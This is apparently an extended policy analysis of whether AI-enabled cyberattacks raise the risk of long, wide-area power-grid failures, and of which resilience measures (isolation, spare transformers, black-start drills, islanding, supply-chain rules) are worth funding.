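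The best evidence that Daybreak helps utilities comes from OpenAI's own account of the attacks on American water systems. Utilities and states used its models to check code and settings, develop patches and confirm that they worked, while the water systems kept running. This suggests that AI can help fix flaws as well as find them, but OpenAI did not report how many systems the teams fixed or whether the fixes stopped any attacks. OpenAI wants organisations to use the $1 billion of access within six months, but controllers will need protection for much longer.

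Ukraine may provide a harder test. According to *OpenAI, Ukraine partner on ‘Daybreak’ program to protect power grids* (Johnson, 2026), the Ukrainian government plans to use Daybreak to automate security work in critical infrastructure during the war with Russia.

In October, Anthropic began sending models, engineers and threat research to companies that already protect infrastructure, including Dragos, Nozomi Networks and Rockwell Automation. These companies know industrial equipment, so they can judge whether a fix is safe better than an AI developer can. But Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, found it unclear how they would test and install fixes without disrupting utilities, or who would pay for the computing.

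Small utilities may gain more from ordinary help. Accenture, Dragos and the SANS Institute are spending $10 million on monitoring tools, installation and training for up to 500 electric, gas and water utilities, according to *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity* (Greig, 2026). That is about $20,000 each if all 500 take part. The scheme is open to utilities with annual revenue below $100 million, which the organisers say is 97% of utilities. It started too recently to have shown results.

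Britain's planned Cyber Shield would use AI agents to find weaknesses and threats, and later to repair systems automatically, according to Conventus Law. The government has invited infrastructure operators to help develop it.

Most of this help goes to organisations with little money, which makes sense if the aim is to prevent many local disruptions. A wide blackout depends more on large plants and major substations. In the Johns Hopkins simulation, protecting only the 20 largest plants greatly reduced the odds that moderately skilled attackers would succeed. Small sites still deserve some protection because attackers can use them to reach larger ones, as they did with a minor wind farm in Poland.

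### Protections that don't depend on faster software

The NCSC's first recommendation in December was to remove internet access from anything that doesn't need it. For systems that must stay online, it wants organisations to install patches within hours. It advises them to disconnect or replace any old system they can't scan, patch or monitor, and to assume until then that an intruder may already be inside. Disconnection suits industrial equipment because it protects a controller from remote attackers even if nobody ever fixes the controller's flaws.

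Some evidence suggests that this would stop real attacks. The AI-written scripts that American agencies warned about in August worked against controllers that owners had left exposed or poorly protected. But the attackers in Poland reached one plant through a private mobile-data network, so operators have to look for other connections too. NCSC New Zealand's *Frontier AI* (2026) also recommends that organisations check whether they can detect and contain an intruder who gets past the first barrier.

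Hardware can enforce some of these limits. A one-way gateway lets a plant send data to planners while physically preventing commands from coming back, but suppliers can then no longer repair the equipment remotely. Some controllers have a key switch that blocks changes to their programs, but it works only if staff keep it in the locked position. At the Saudi petrochemical plant that hackers accidentally shut down in 2017, staff had left the switch in the position that allowed changes.

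Other devices protect the machine even after an attacker controls its software. Many older steam turbines have a spring-loaded bolt that moves outward if the shaft spins too fast and triggers a valve that cuts off the steam. An attacker can't hack this mechanism because it has no code. Newer turbines often use electronic sensors, which are more precise and easier to test, but engineers need to keep them separate from the computers that an intruder might reach.

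The Johns Hopkins simulation shows roughly how much such devices could matter. Suppose AI gets attackers into every control room, they find generators they could damage at half the plants, and they can defeat the protection at 40% of those. Their plant compromise rate is then 20%, and about 60% of their campaigns succeed. If mechanical protection reduced the 40% to 10%, the rate would fall to 5% and almost every campaign would fail, even though the attackers could still enter every control room. The protection would shut the generators down, so a blackout could still occur, but operators would have working machines to restart.

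Utilities can also prepare to run without outside connections. In July 2026, the American cyber defence agency CISA, with Australian and other partners, published advice on isolating vital industrial systems during a crisis (CISA, 2026). The advice is part of CI Fortify, a programme that asks operators to prepare to work without the internet, reliable telecommunications or suppliers, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. Operators should be able to continue "for weeks to months" and practise replacing damaged systems or switching to manual control, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

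Manual control worked quickly in Ukraine but may be harder on a more automated grid, so a full rehearsal is much better preparation than a written plan. Isolating systems may also cut operators off from weather forecasts, data from neighbouring grids and control over small solar installations. Isolating too readily makes the grid harder to run for no benefit, but if operators wait for proof of an attack, the malware may already be inside.

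## Should AI raise the priority of infrastructure resilience?

Rehearsals, spare equipment and isolation plans cost money that governments and utilities could spend on other dangers. AI strengthens the case for these measures, but probably by much less than it raises the risk of a cyberattack, because storms, accidents and wars can also cause long blackouts. If cyberattacks account for a tenth of the risk of a long blackout, making them five times as likely raises the total risk by only 40%. The increase would be much larger if cyberattacks were already the main threat, and published estimates are too rough to rule that out.

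### How people rank catastrophic risks

People who compare global catastrophic risks, such as pandemics, nuclear war and dangerous AI, usually ask how likely a disaster is, how bad it would be, how much harm another dollar would prevent, and how much others already spend. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), the international standard ISO 31000 advises organisations to rank risks by likelihood multiplied by impact, then divide their effort in proportion to expected harm.

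Dividing money among dangers in proportion to their expected losses can waste some of it. Suppose one danger causes expected losses of $10 billion a year and another causes $1 billion. Utilities have already taken the cheap precautions against the larger danger, so spending another $100 million on it would prevent $50 million of losses. If the same $100 million would prevent $300 million of losses from the smaller danger, because everyone has neglected it, the money should go to the smaller danger.

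Whether a blackout counts as catastrophic depends on the definition. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) describes a catastrophic risk as one of widespread harm, such as several million deaths or severe disruption to the global order. An existential risk is worse because it threatens humanity's long-term potential. GovAI's $100 billion blackout would be a national disaster, but the loss is only about a third of 1% of annual US GDP. It would meet Chin's definition of catastrophic only if it killed far more people than past blackouts have or helped start a major war.

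### What experts and forecasters expect

Saeri and colleagues asked 272 AI experts in late 2025 to judge 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. For the category that includes cyberattacks, the experts' average estimate was a 21% chance of a catastrophe between late 2025 and late 2030 if governments and companies added no new protections specific to AI (95% confidence interval about 15–28%). With practical, cost-effective protections, the estimate fell to 12%.

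The 21% covers cyberattacks, AI-assisted biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, and autonomous weapons such as drones. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to things like democracy or privacy. Spread evenly over five years, 21% is about 4.6% a year. Saeri and colleagues did not ask how much of that came from attacks on power grids, so it should not be read as the chance of a long blackout.

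The absolute probabilities are also doubtful. Even with the protections in place, the experts gave each of the 24 risks at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be at least 71%. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the figures because the risks are probably linked, and describe the percentages as a summary of beliefs, not measured frequencies. The scale may also have confused some experts. Its "severe" level stopped at $10 billion in losses and its "catastrophic" level began at $100 billion, which left no obvious place for a $50 billion disaster.

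The ranking of risks may be more reliable than the percentages. When the experts were asked to choose their three greatest concerns, 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, a larger share than for any other risk.

Forecasting sites have asked narrower questions. Two on Metaculus, *Will an attack on the US electric grid cause a significant power outage* (2017) and *Will an attack on the electrical grid cause an extended power outage*, covered attacks of any kind. Another Metaculus question, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country be widely...* (dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023), and the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will an AI-enabled cyber-attack, attributed to a state actor, cause significant disruption* (2025) were about AI in particular. The table paraphrases the questions.

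| Question | Source | Chance of yes | Outcome |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Will an attack on the US grid cause a significant power outage by the end of 2018? | Metaculus, 2017 | 5% | No |
| Will an attack on the grid cause an extended outage in a major US city? | Metaculus, undated | 5% | No |
| Will people widely blame an AI cyberattack for an infrastructure disaster costing over $1 billion in a G20 country before 2025? | dschwarz and will_aldred | 1% | No |
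| Will an AI-enabled attack by a state significantly disrupt critical infrastructure in a G20 country before July 2026? | RAND Forecasting Initiative | 4% | No |
| Will a cyberattack on AI systems cause a significant US blackout before 2028? | Metaculus, listed beside the question by dschwarz and will_aldred | 11% in late 2025 | Open |

None of these questions is about a wide-area, long-duration outage. The 11%, which looks the most alarming, is for hackers attacking AI systems, not using them. RAND's threshold was low, since a two-hour service interruption or a loss of more than $1 million could have counted. Its 4% is the last forecast before the question closed, when there was almost no time left for an attack, so it is weak evidence of what forecasters expected six months earlier. The attacks on American water systems came just after the deadline, and AI's role in them is only suspected.

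The outcomes of the three closed Metaculus forecasts are weak evidence about whether the forecasts were too high or too low. If the forecasts were exactly right and the events were independent, all three answers would be "no" 89% of the time. If the true chances were three times as high, that would still happen 70% of the time.

### What a fivefold increase would change

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has a 1% chance each year of a wide, long grid failure from causes other than cyberattack, and that cyberattack adds 0.1 percentage points. If AI makes such attacks five times as likely, they add 0.5 points, and the total rises from 1.1% to 1.5%. Protection that works equally well against every cause then becomes only about 36% more valuable.

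If each failure costs $100 billion, a measure that halves the chance of failure from any cause would prevent an average of $550 million in losses a year before AI raises the cyber risk and $750 million a year afterward. A measure that halves only the cyber risk would prevent $50 million a year before and $250 million after. AI makes the cyber measure five times as valuable, but the general measure still prevents three times as much loss. The cyber measure would therefore be the better purchase only if it cost less than a third as much.

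The result depends mostly on how large the cyber risk was to begin with:

**Increase in the value of general resilience = cyber's share of the original risk × (increase in cyber risk − 1)**

In this formula, a fivefold increase in cyber risk is entered as 5. The table keeps the original total at 1.1% and varies only cyber's share of it.

| Yearly cyber risk before AI | Yearly risk from other causes | Total before | Total after a fivefold rise in cyber risk | Value of general resilience |
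|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.5% | 1.4 times as high |
| 0.55% | 0.55% | 1.1% | 3.3% | 3 times as high |
| 1.0% | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.1% | 4.6 times as high |

If cyberattack was already the largest cause, as in the bottom row, AI raises the value of general resilience almost as much as the value of protection against hackers. The choice between them then depends mainly on cost.

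Past blackouts point towards the top row. *Lights Out* (Johansmeyer, 2025) cites a count of 34 major blackouts worldwide that lasted more than 100 hours between 1965 and 2015. Natural disasters caused most of them. But many long blackouts affect only one region, and the widest accidental ones have usually ended within days. Blackouts that are both wide and long are rarer and may require several failures at once, which a determined attacker could arrange. Cyberattacks therefore probably make up a larger share of the risk for the largest outages, especially if a major war is likely.

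The example also treats every failure as equally costly. If attackers obstructed repairs so that a cyber outage cost twice as much as any other, the fivefold increase would raise expected losses by 67%. General measures might also work less well against attackers trying to defeat them.

### The case for raising the priority now

The non-profit Center for AI Safety argues in *AI Is Assisting Cyberattacks* that AI able to attack critical infrastructure from start to finish could be "a new superweapon" as harmful to society as nuclear weapons. Such AI might also be easier to obtain than a nuclear weapon, which could upset the balance of power between countries.

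CSIS bases its case on a lack of preparation. CISA coordinates the civilian response to a national cyber emergency, but it has no clear authority to direct other government departments. Private companies own most American infrastructure and mostly don't have to cooperate with the government. Some services that share threat information have lost funding and now charge membership fees, which small companies may not be able to afford. CSIS wants a stronger lead agency, free information services and more joint exercises with companies.

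The comparison with nuclear weapons goes well beyond the evidence. A nuclear weapon destroys a city at once, whereas a grid attacker has to get past protective equipment at many sites and then keep repair crews from restoring power for a week. The CSIS paper opens with an imagined crisis in 2030, in which power, banks, phones and fuel all fail, but does not estimate its probability.

Most of what CSIS proposes would be worth doing even if AI-enabled cyberattacks were unlikely to cause a wide, long-lasting grid failure. An agency with clear authority and a practised way of working with power companies would also help after a hurricane. Expensive measures need better evidence, because their value depends much more on how likely such a failure is.

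The best reason not to wait for that evidence is that some protections take years to put in place. Suppose a programme takes four years to complete and the cyber risk jumps two years from now. A government that starts today will be exposed to the higher risk for two years, while one that waits for the jump will be exposed for four. In the worked example, a measure that halved the total risk would prevent $750 million of losses each year once the risk had jumped, so waiting would add $1.5 billion in losses. The government would have to weigh that against the cost of spending early on a danger that might never grow.

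### Would such an AI be more dangerous elsewhere?

AI companies often set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger stronger precautions. If a model reaches one, the company might delay its release or limit who can use it. GovAI concluded that its $100 billion blackout scenario is "poorly suited" to triggering costly precautions designed for that scenario alone.

An AI able to guide unskilled attackers through such a large operation would probably be more dangerous in other areas, so a company watching for those dangers should have acted by then. A threshold based on what leading states could do would be hard to interpret, because something other than a lack of ability may be stopping them.

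GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* offers a rough comparison. It considers an AI that would enable a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop, within three months, the kind of powerful attack code that WannaCry and NotPetya used. If anyone could use that AI without safeguards, the expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1–10 billion a year. In the worked example, AI adds 0.4 percentage points to the yearly chance of a $100 billion blackout. That raises expected damage by $400 million a year, so the increase from worms would be 2.5 to 25 times as large.

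The grid figure is invented, and the worm estimate draws partly on a survey of only 17 to 21 people per round, so the comparison shows only that GovAI's argument is plausible. In that survey, the median cybersecurity expert expected AI to reach this level in 2031, and the median forecaster expected it in 2029. GovAI now considers both dates conservative because of the progress Claude Mythos represents.

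A greater danger elsewhere doesn't make the danger to the grid smaller. A government can act on both if each measure prevents more harm than it costs. An AI company's threshold also can't protect a power plant from an open-weight model that anyone can already run. GovAI's argument is about when to impose costly precautions for this one scenario, so a utility can accept it and still buy spare transformers.

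The argument also depends on the order in which AI develops dangerous abilities. If models became excellent at hacking while still poor at tasks such as designing biological weapons, the grid might be among the first things at risk. Companies that watched only for the other dangers would then act too late.

GovAI suggests an alternative threshold, based on attacks that cause $10 billion of damage, which would give earlier warning. If a $10 billion attack requires 10 targets and a $100 billion attack requires 100, and the number of targets an AI can handle doubles every six months, the lower threshold would give about 20 months more warning. Events of roughly that cost have also happened before, including NotPetya and perhaps the 2003 blackout, so researchers can check their estimates against them. GovAI still thinks the larger scenario is useful for understanding smaller attacks on infrastructure.

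### Are cyber outages too easy to reverse?

Johansmeyer, who has worked in insurance, thinks fear of a blackout caused by hackers may divert money and attention from more pressing threats. In a database of 873 state-linked cyber operations from 2005 to 2023, he found only eight that destroyed data or sabotaged equipment at energy sites. He argues that people can usually undo the damage quickly, and that society copes with blackouts better than planners fear.

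Johansmeyer's main evidence comes from blackouts that were not caused by hacking. Hurricane Ida left more than a million households in Louisiana without power in 2021, many of them for over a week in extreme heat. Another major hurricane had hit the state the year before, and the Covid-19 pandemic was still under way, yet there was no civil unrest. The main exception is New York in 1977, where rioting during a 25-hour blackout may have caused up to 80% of the economic damage. He counts only 22 cases worldwide since 1970 of a disaster leading to unrest, although earlier researchers had counted 176 or more.

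Ida also suggests how deadly a long blackout might be. The storm and its aftermath killed more than 80 people. If a million households are about 2.5 million people, the same death rate among 100 million people would mean about 3,200 deaths. That figure includes people killed by the storm itself, so it may be too high for a blackout alone. It may also be far too low, because fewer places could send help during a blackout that large. But the death rate would have to be about 300 times as high to reach the million deaths in the Delphi study's definition of a catastrophe.

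Johansmeyer is less convincing when he criticises the Lloyd's scenario. He points out that the scenario affects about twice as many people as the 2003 blackout but costs at least 24 times as much. Most of that difference comes from longer outages and from counting five years of lost output. The mildest version of the scenario causes roughly seven times as many person-days without power as the 2003 blackout, and its direct losses are about six times the highest common estimate for 2003.

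The reversibility argument also relies on conditions an attacker could try to remove, such as help from unaffected regions. Johansmeyer acknowledged that the malware Russia used in April 2022 was meant to make restoration harder, but still thought an outage of a week or more unlikely. Because the attack failed, nobody knows how long the power would have stayed off.

Even if he is right that hackers can't threaten civilisation, a blackout could still be worth preventing. He does not recommend cutting cyber defence, and he credits two decades of better security with limiting the damage from attacks. He also concludes that the ability to recover quickly is crucial, which supports many of the measures that people more worried about AI would choose.

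### Which measures help whatever the cause?

A utility can't know whether its next emergency will be a cyberattack or an ice storm, so the table compares measures by how many kinds of emergency they cover.

| Measure | Causes it covers | Benefit | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare transformers | Anything that damages transformers | Faster repairs | Expensive, and may not fit every site |
| Black-start drills | Any total blackout | Reveals faulty plants and plans in advance | Can't replace damaged equipment |
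| Offline backups | Cyberattacks, bad updates and failed computers | Faster recovery of control systems | Can't repair machinery |
| Food and water without electricity | Any long blackout | Keeps people alive while they wait | Doesn't restore power |
| Planned islanding | Cascading failures | Keeps some regions running | Leaves other regions short of power |
| Patches and network monitoring | Cyberattacks | Stops some attacks before they do harm | No help after a storm |

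Spare transformers suit the worked example well because they could replace units destroyed by a storm, a bomb or a hacker. New ones can take a year or more to arrive, so even a few spares could help.

Black-start drills are much cheaper. Both of Portugal's black-start plants failed at first in 2025, which is the kind of problem a realistic test might uncover. Drills would be more useful if operators practised with their usual computers and phones switched off, since a cyberattack could disable those too.

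Offline backups are copies of software and equipment settings that utilities keep disconnected from any network. They protect against hackers, faulty updates and control room fires, all of which can destroy data. But an intruder may be in the network for months before anyone notices, so a utility needs some copies that predate the intrusion. It also has to practise restoring them.

Preparing food and water supplies reduces the harm from a blackout rather than its probability. Water utilities need electricity for pumping and treatment, and shops need it for refrigeration and card payments. Stored water, food that keeps without a fridge, generators with enough fuel and a way to pay without a network would help after any disaster. People worried about the worst cases have the most reason to make these preparations, which still work if engineers fail to restore the grid.

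A measure that protects only against cyberattacks can still be worth buying. According to Batteries International, the security company Centrii estimated that bringing the batteries on the Texas grid up to a recognised security standard would cost $0.8–2.8 billion, and that a coordinated attack on them could cause $12–65 billion of damage. If there was a 5% chance of such an attack and the upgrade prevented it completely, the upgrade would save an average of $0.6–3.3 billion, which might or might not cover its cost. Centrii puts the chance of an attack at 92% within five years, which would make the upgrade an obvious bargain, but a buyer should want independent evidence for that figure.

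### Planned islanding

Stockton wants the United States to prepare to split its interconnections into islands, each covering several states, if an attack threatens a cascading failure. Each island would balance its own supply and demand. The boundaries would follow the territories of balancing authorities, the organisations that already do this job.

The islands would use existing power plants and lines. Stockton contrasts them with microgrids, small local networks with their own generators, which can keep a hospital or military base running. A microgrid is usually too small to include the water utility that the hospital depends on, while an island covering several states would include both. Stockton also thinks the country could never afford enough microgrids.

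Once separated, an island would be protected from power swings and voltage problems elsewhere on the grid, but malware can still spread between utilities over computer networks. The island also couldn't import power. California and a few other regions don't generate enough for all their customers, so managers there would supply critical facilities first and leave many other people without power. Stockton accepts that this would damage the economy and endanger lives, but describes islanding as a possible "least bad option".

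Deciding when to separate the grid is difficult because a cascade can spread in seconds, and attackers might disable sensors or falsify the readings that would warn operators. Stockton therefore suggests that the president could order separation based on intelligence that an attack is about to happen. But the warning might come too late, or an enemy might trick the United States into splitting its own grid for no reason. He proposes reducing both dangers with orders that move in stages from preparation to separation.

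An example with invented numbers shows how sure the president would need to be. Suppose islanding leaves 10 million people without power for a week, while a successful attack on the connected grid would leave 100 million without power for the same time. If the islands work perfectly, islanding is worthwhile whenever the chance of such an attack is above 10%. If the attack would still black out half of the other 90 million people even with islanding, the chance has to be above 18%. The required chance would be lower if operators could reconnect the islands within a day of a false alarm.

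In principle, islanding could stop a cascade from any cause, but the president would rarely have time to act in an accident. The 2003 cascade took only seven minutes. Planned islanding is therefore mainly a wartime defence, so its value depends more on the chance of war than the value of a spare transformer does. The planning would have some wider use, because operators who have practised running their area alone should be better prepared to restart it after any blackout.

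### The August 2026 emergency order

The White House order of 26 August 2026 addresses a different weakness, the grid's reliance on foreign equipment. It covers inverters, batteries, transformers, generators, relays, circuit breakers and industrial controllers, along with their software and maintenance. The energy secretary can block a purchase only if the equipment both has links to a country or company of concern and poses an unacceptable risk.

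The order covers suppliers with ties to 24 countries, according to *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* (Martin, 2026). Few of these countries sell much to the American power industry. The main exception is China, which supplies a wide range of equipment.

Much will depend on the detailed rules, which the energy secretary must publish by 24 December 2026. Manufacturers have asked for more clarity, especially about software and digital products whose country of origin may be hard to determine (Walton, 2026, *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid*). The secretary can also publish a list of approved suppliers, and must propose changes to federal purchasing rules that favour American-made energy equipment by late February 2027.

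The order gives two reasons for the restrictions: foreign equipment might contain hidden ways for another government to control it, and a trade dispute or another disruption could cut off supplies, which would slow repairs after a storm as well as an attack. More American factories would help with both problems, but they take time to build. Until they are running, blocking Chinese suppliers could make utilities wait longer for transformers and leave them less prepared for every kind of emergency.

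The order requires the secretary to consider reliability and the availability of secure replacements before directing utilities to disconnect or remove existing equipment, but it sets no similar requirement for blocking new purchases.

The order mentions AI only as one of the industries that have made the country more dependent on electricity, not as a tool for attackers.
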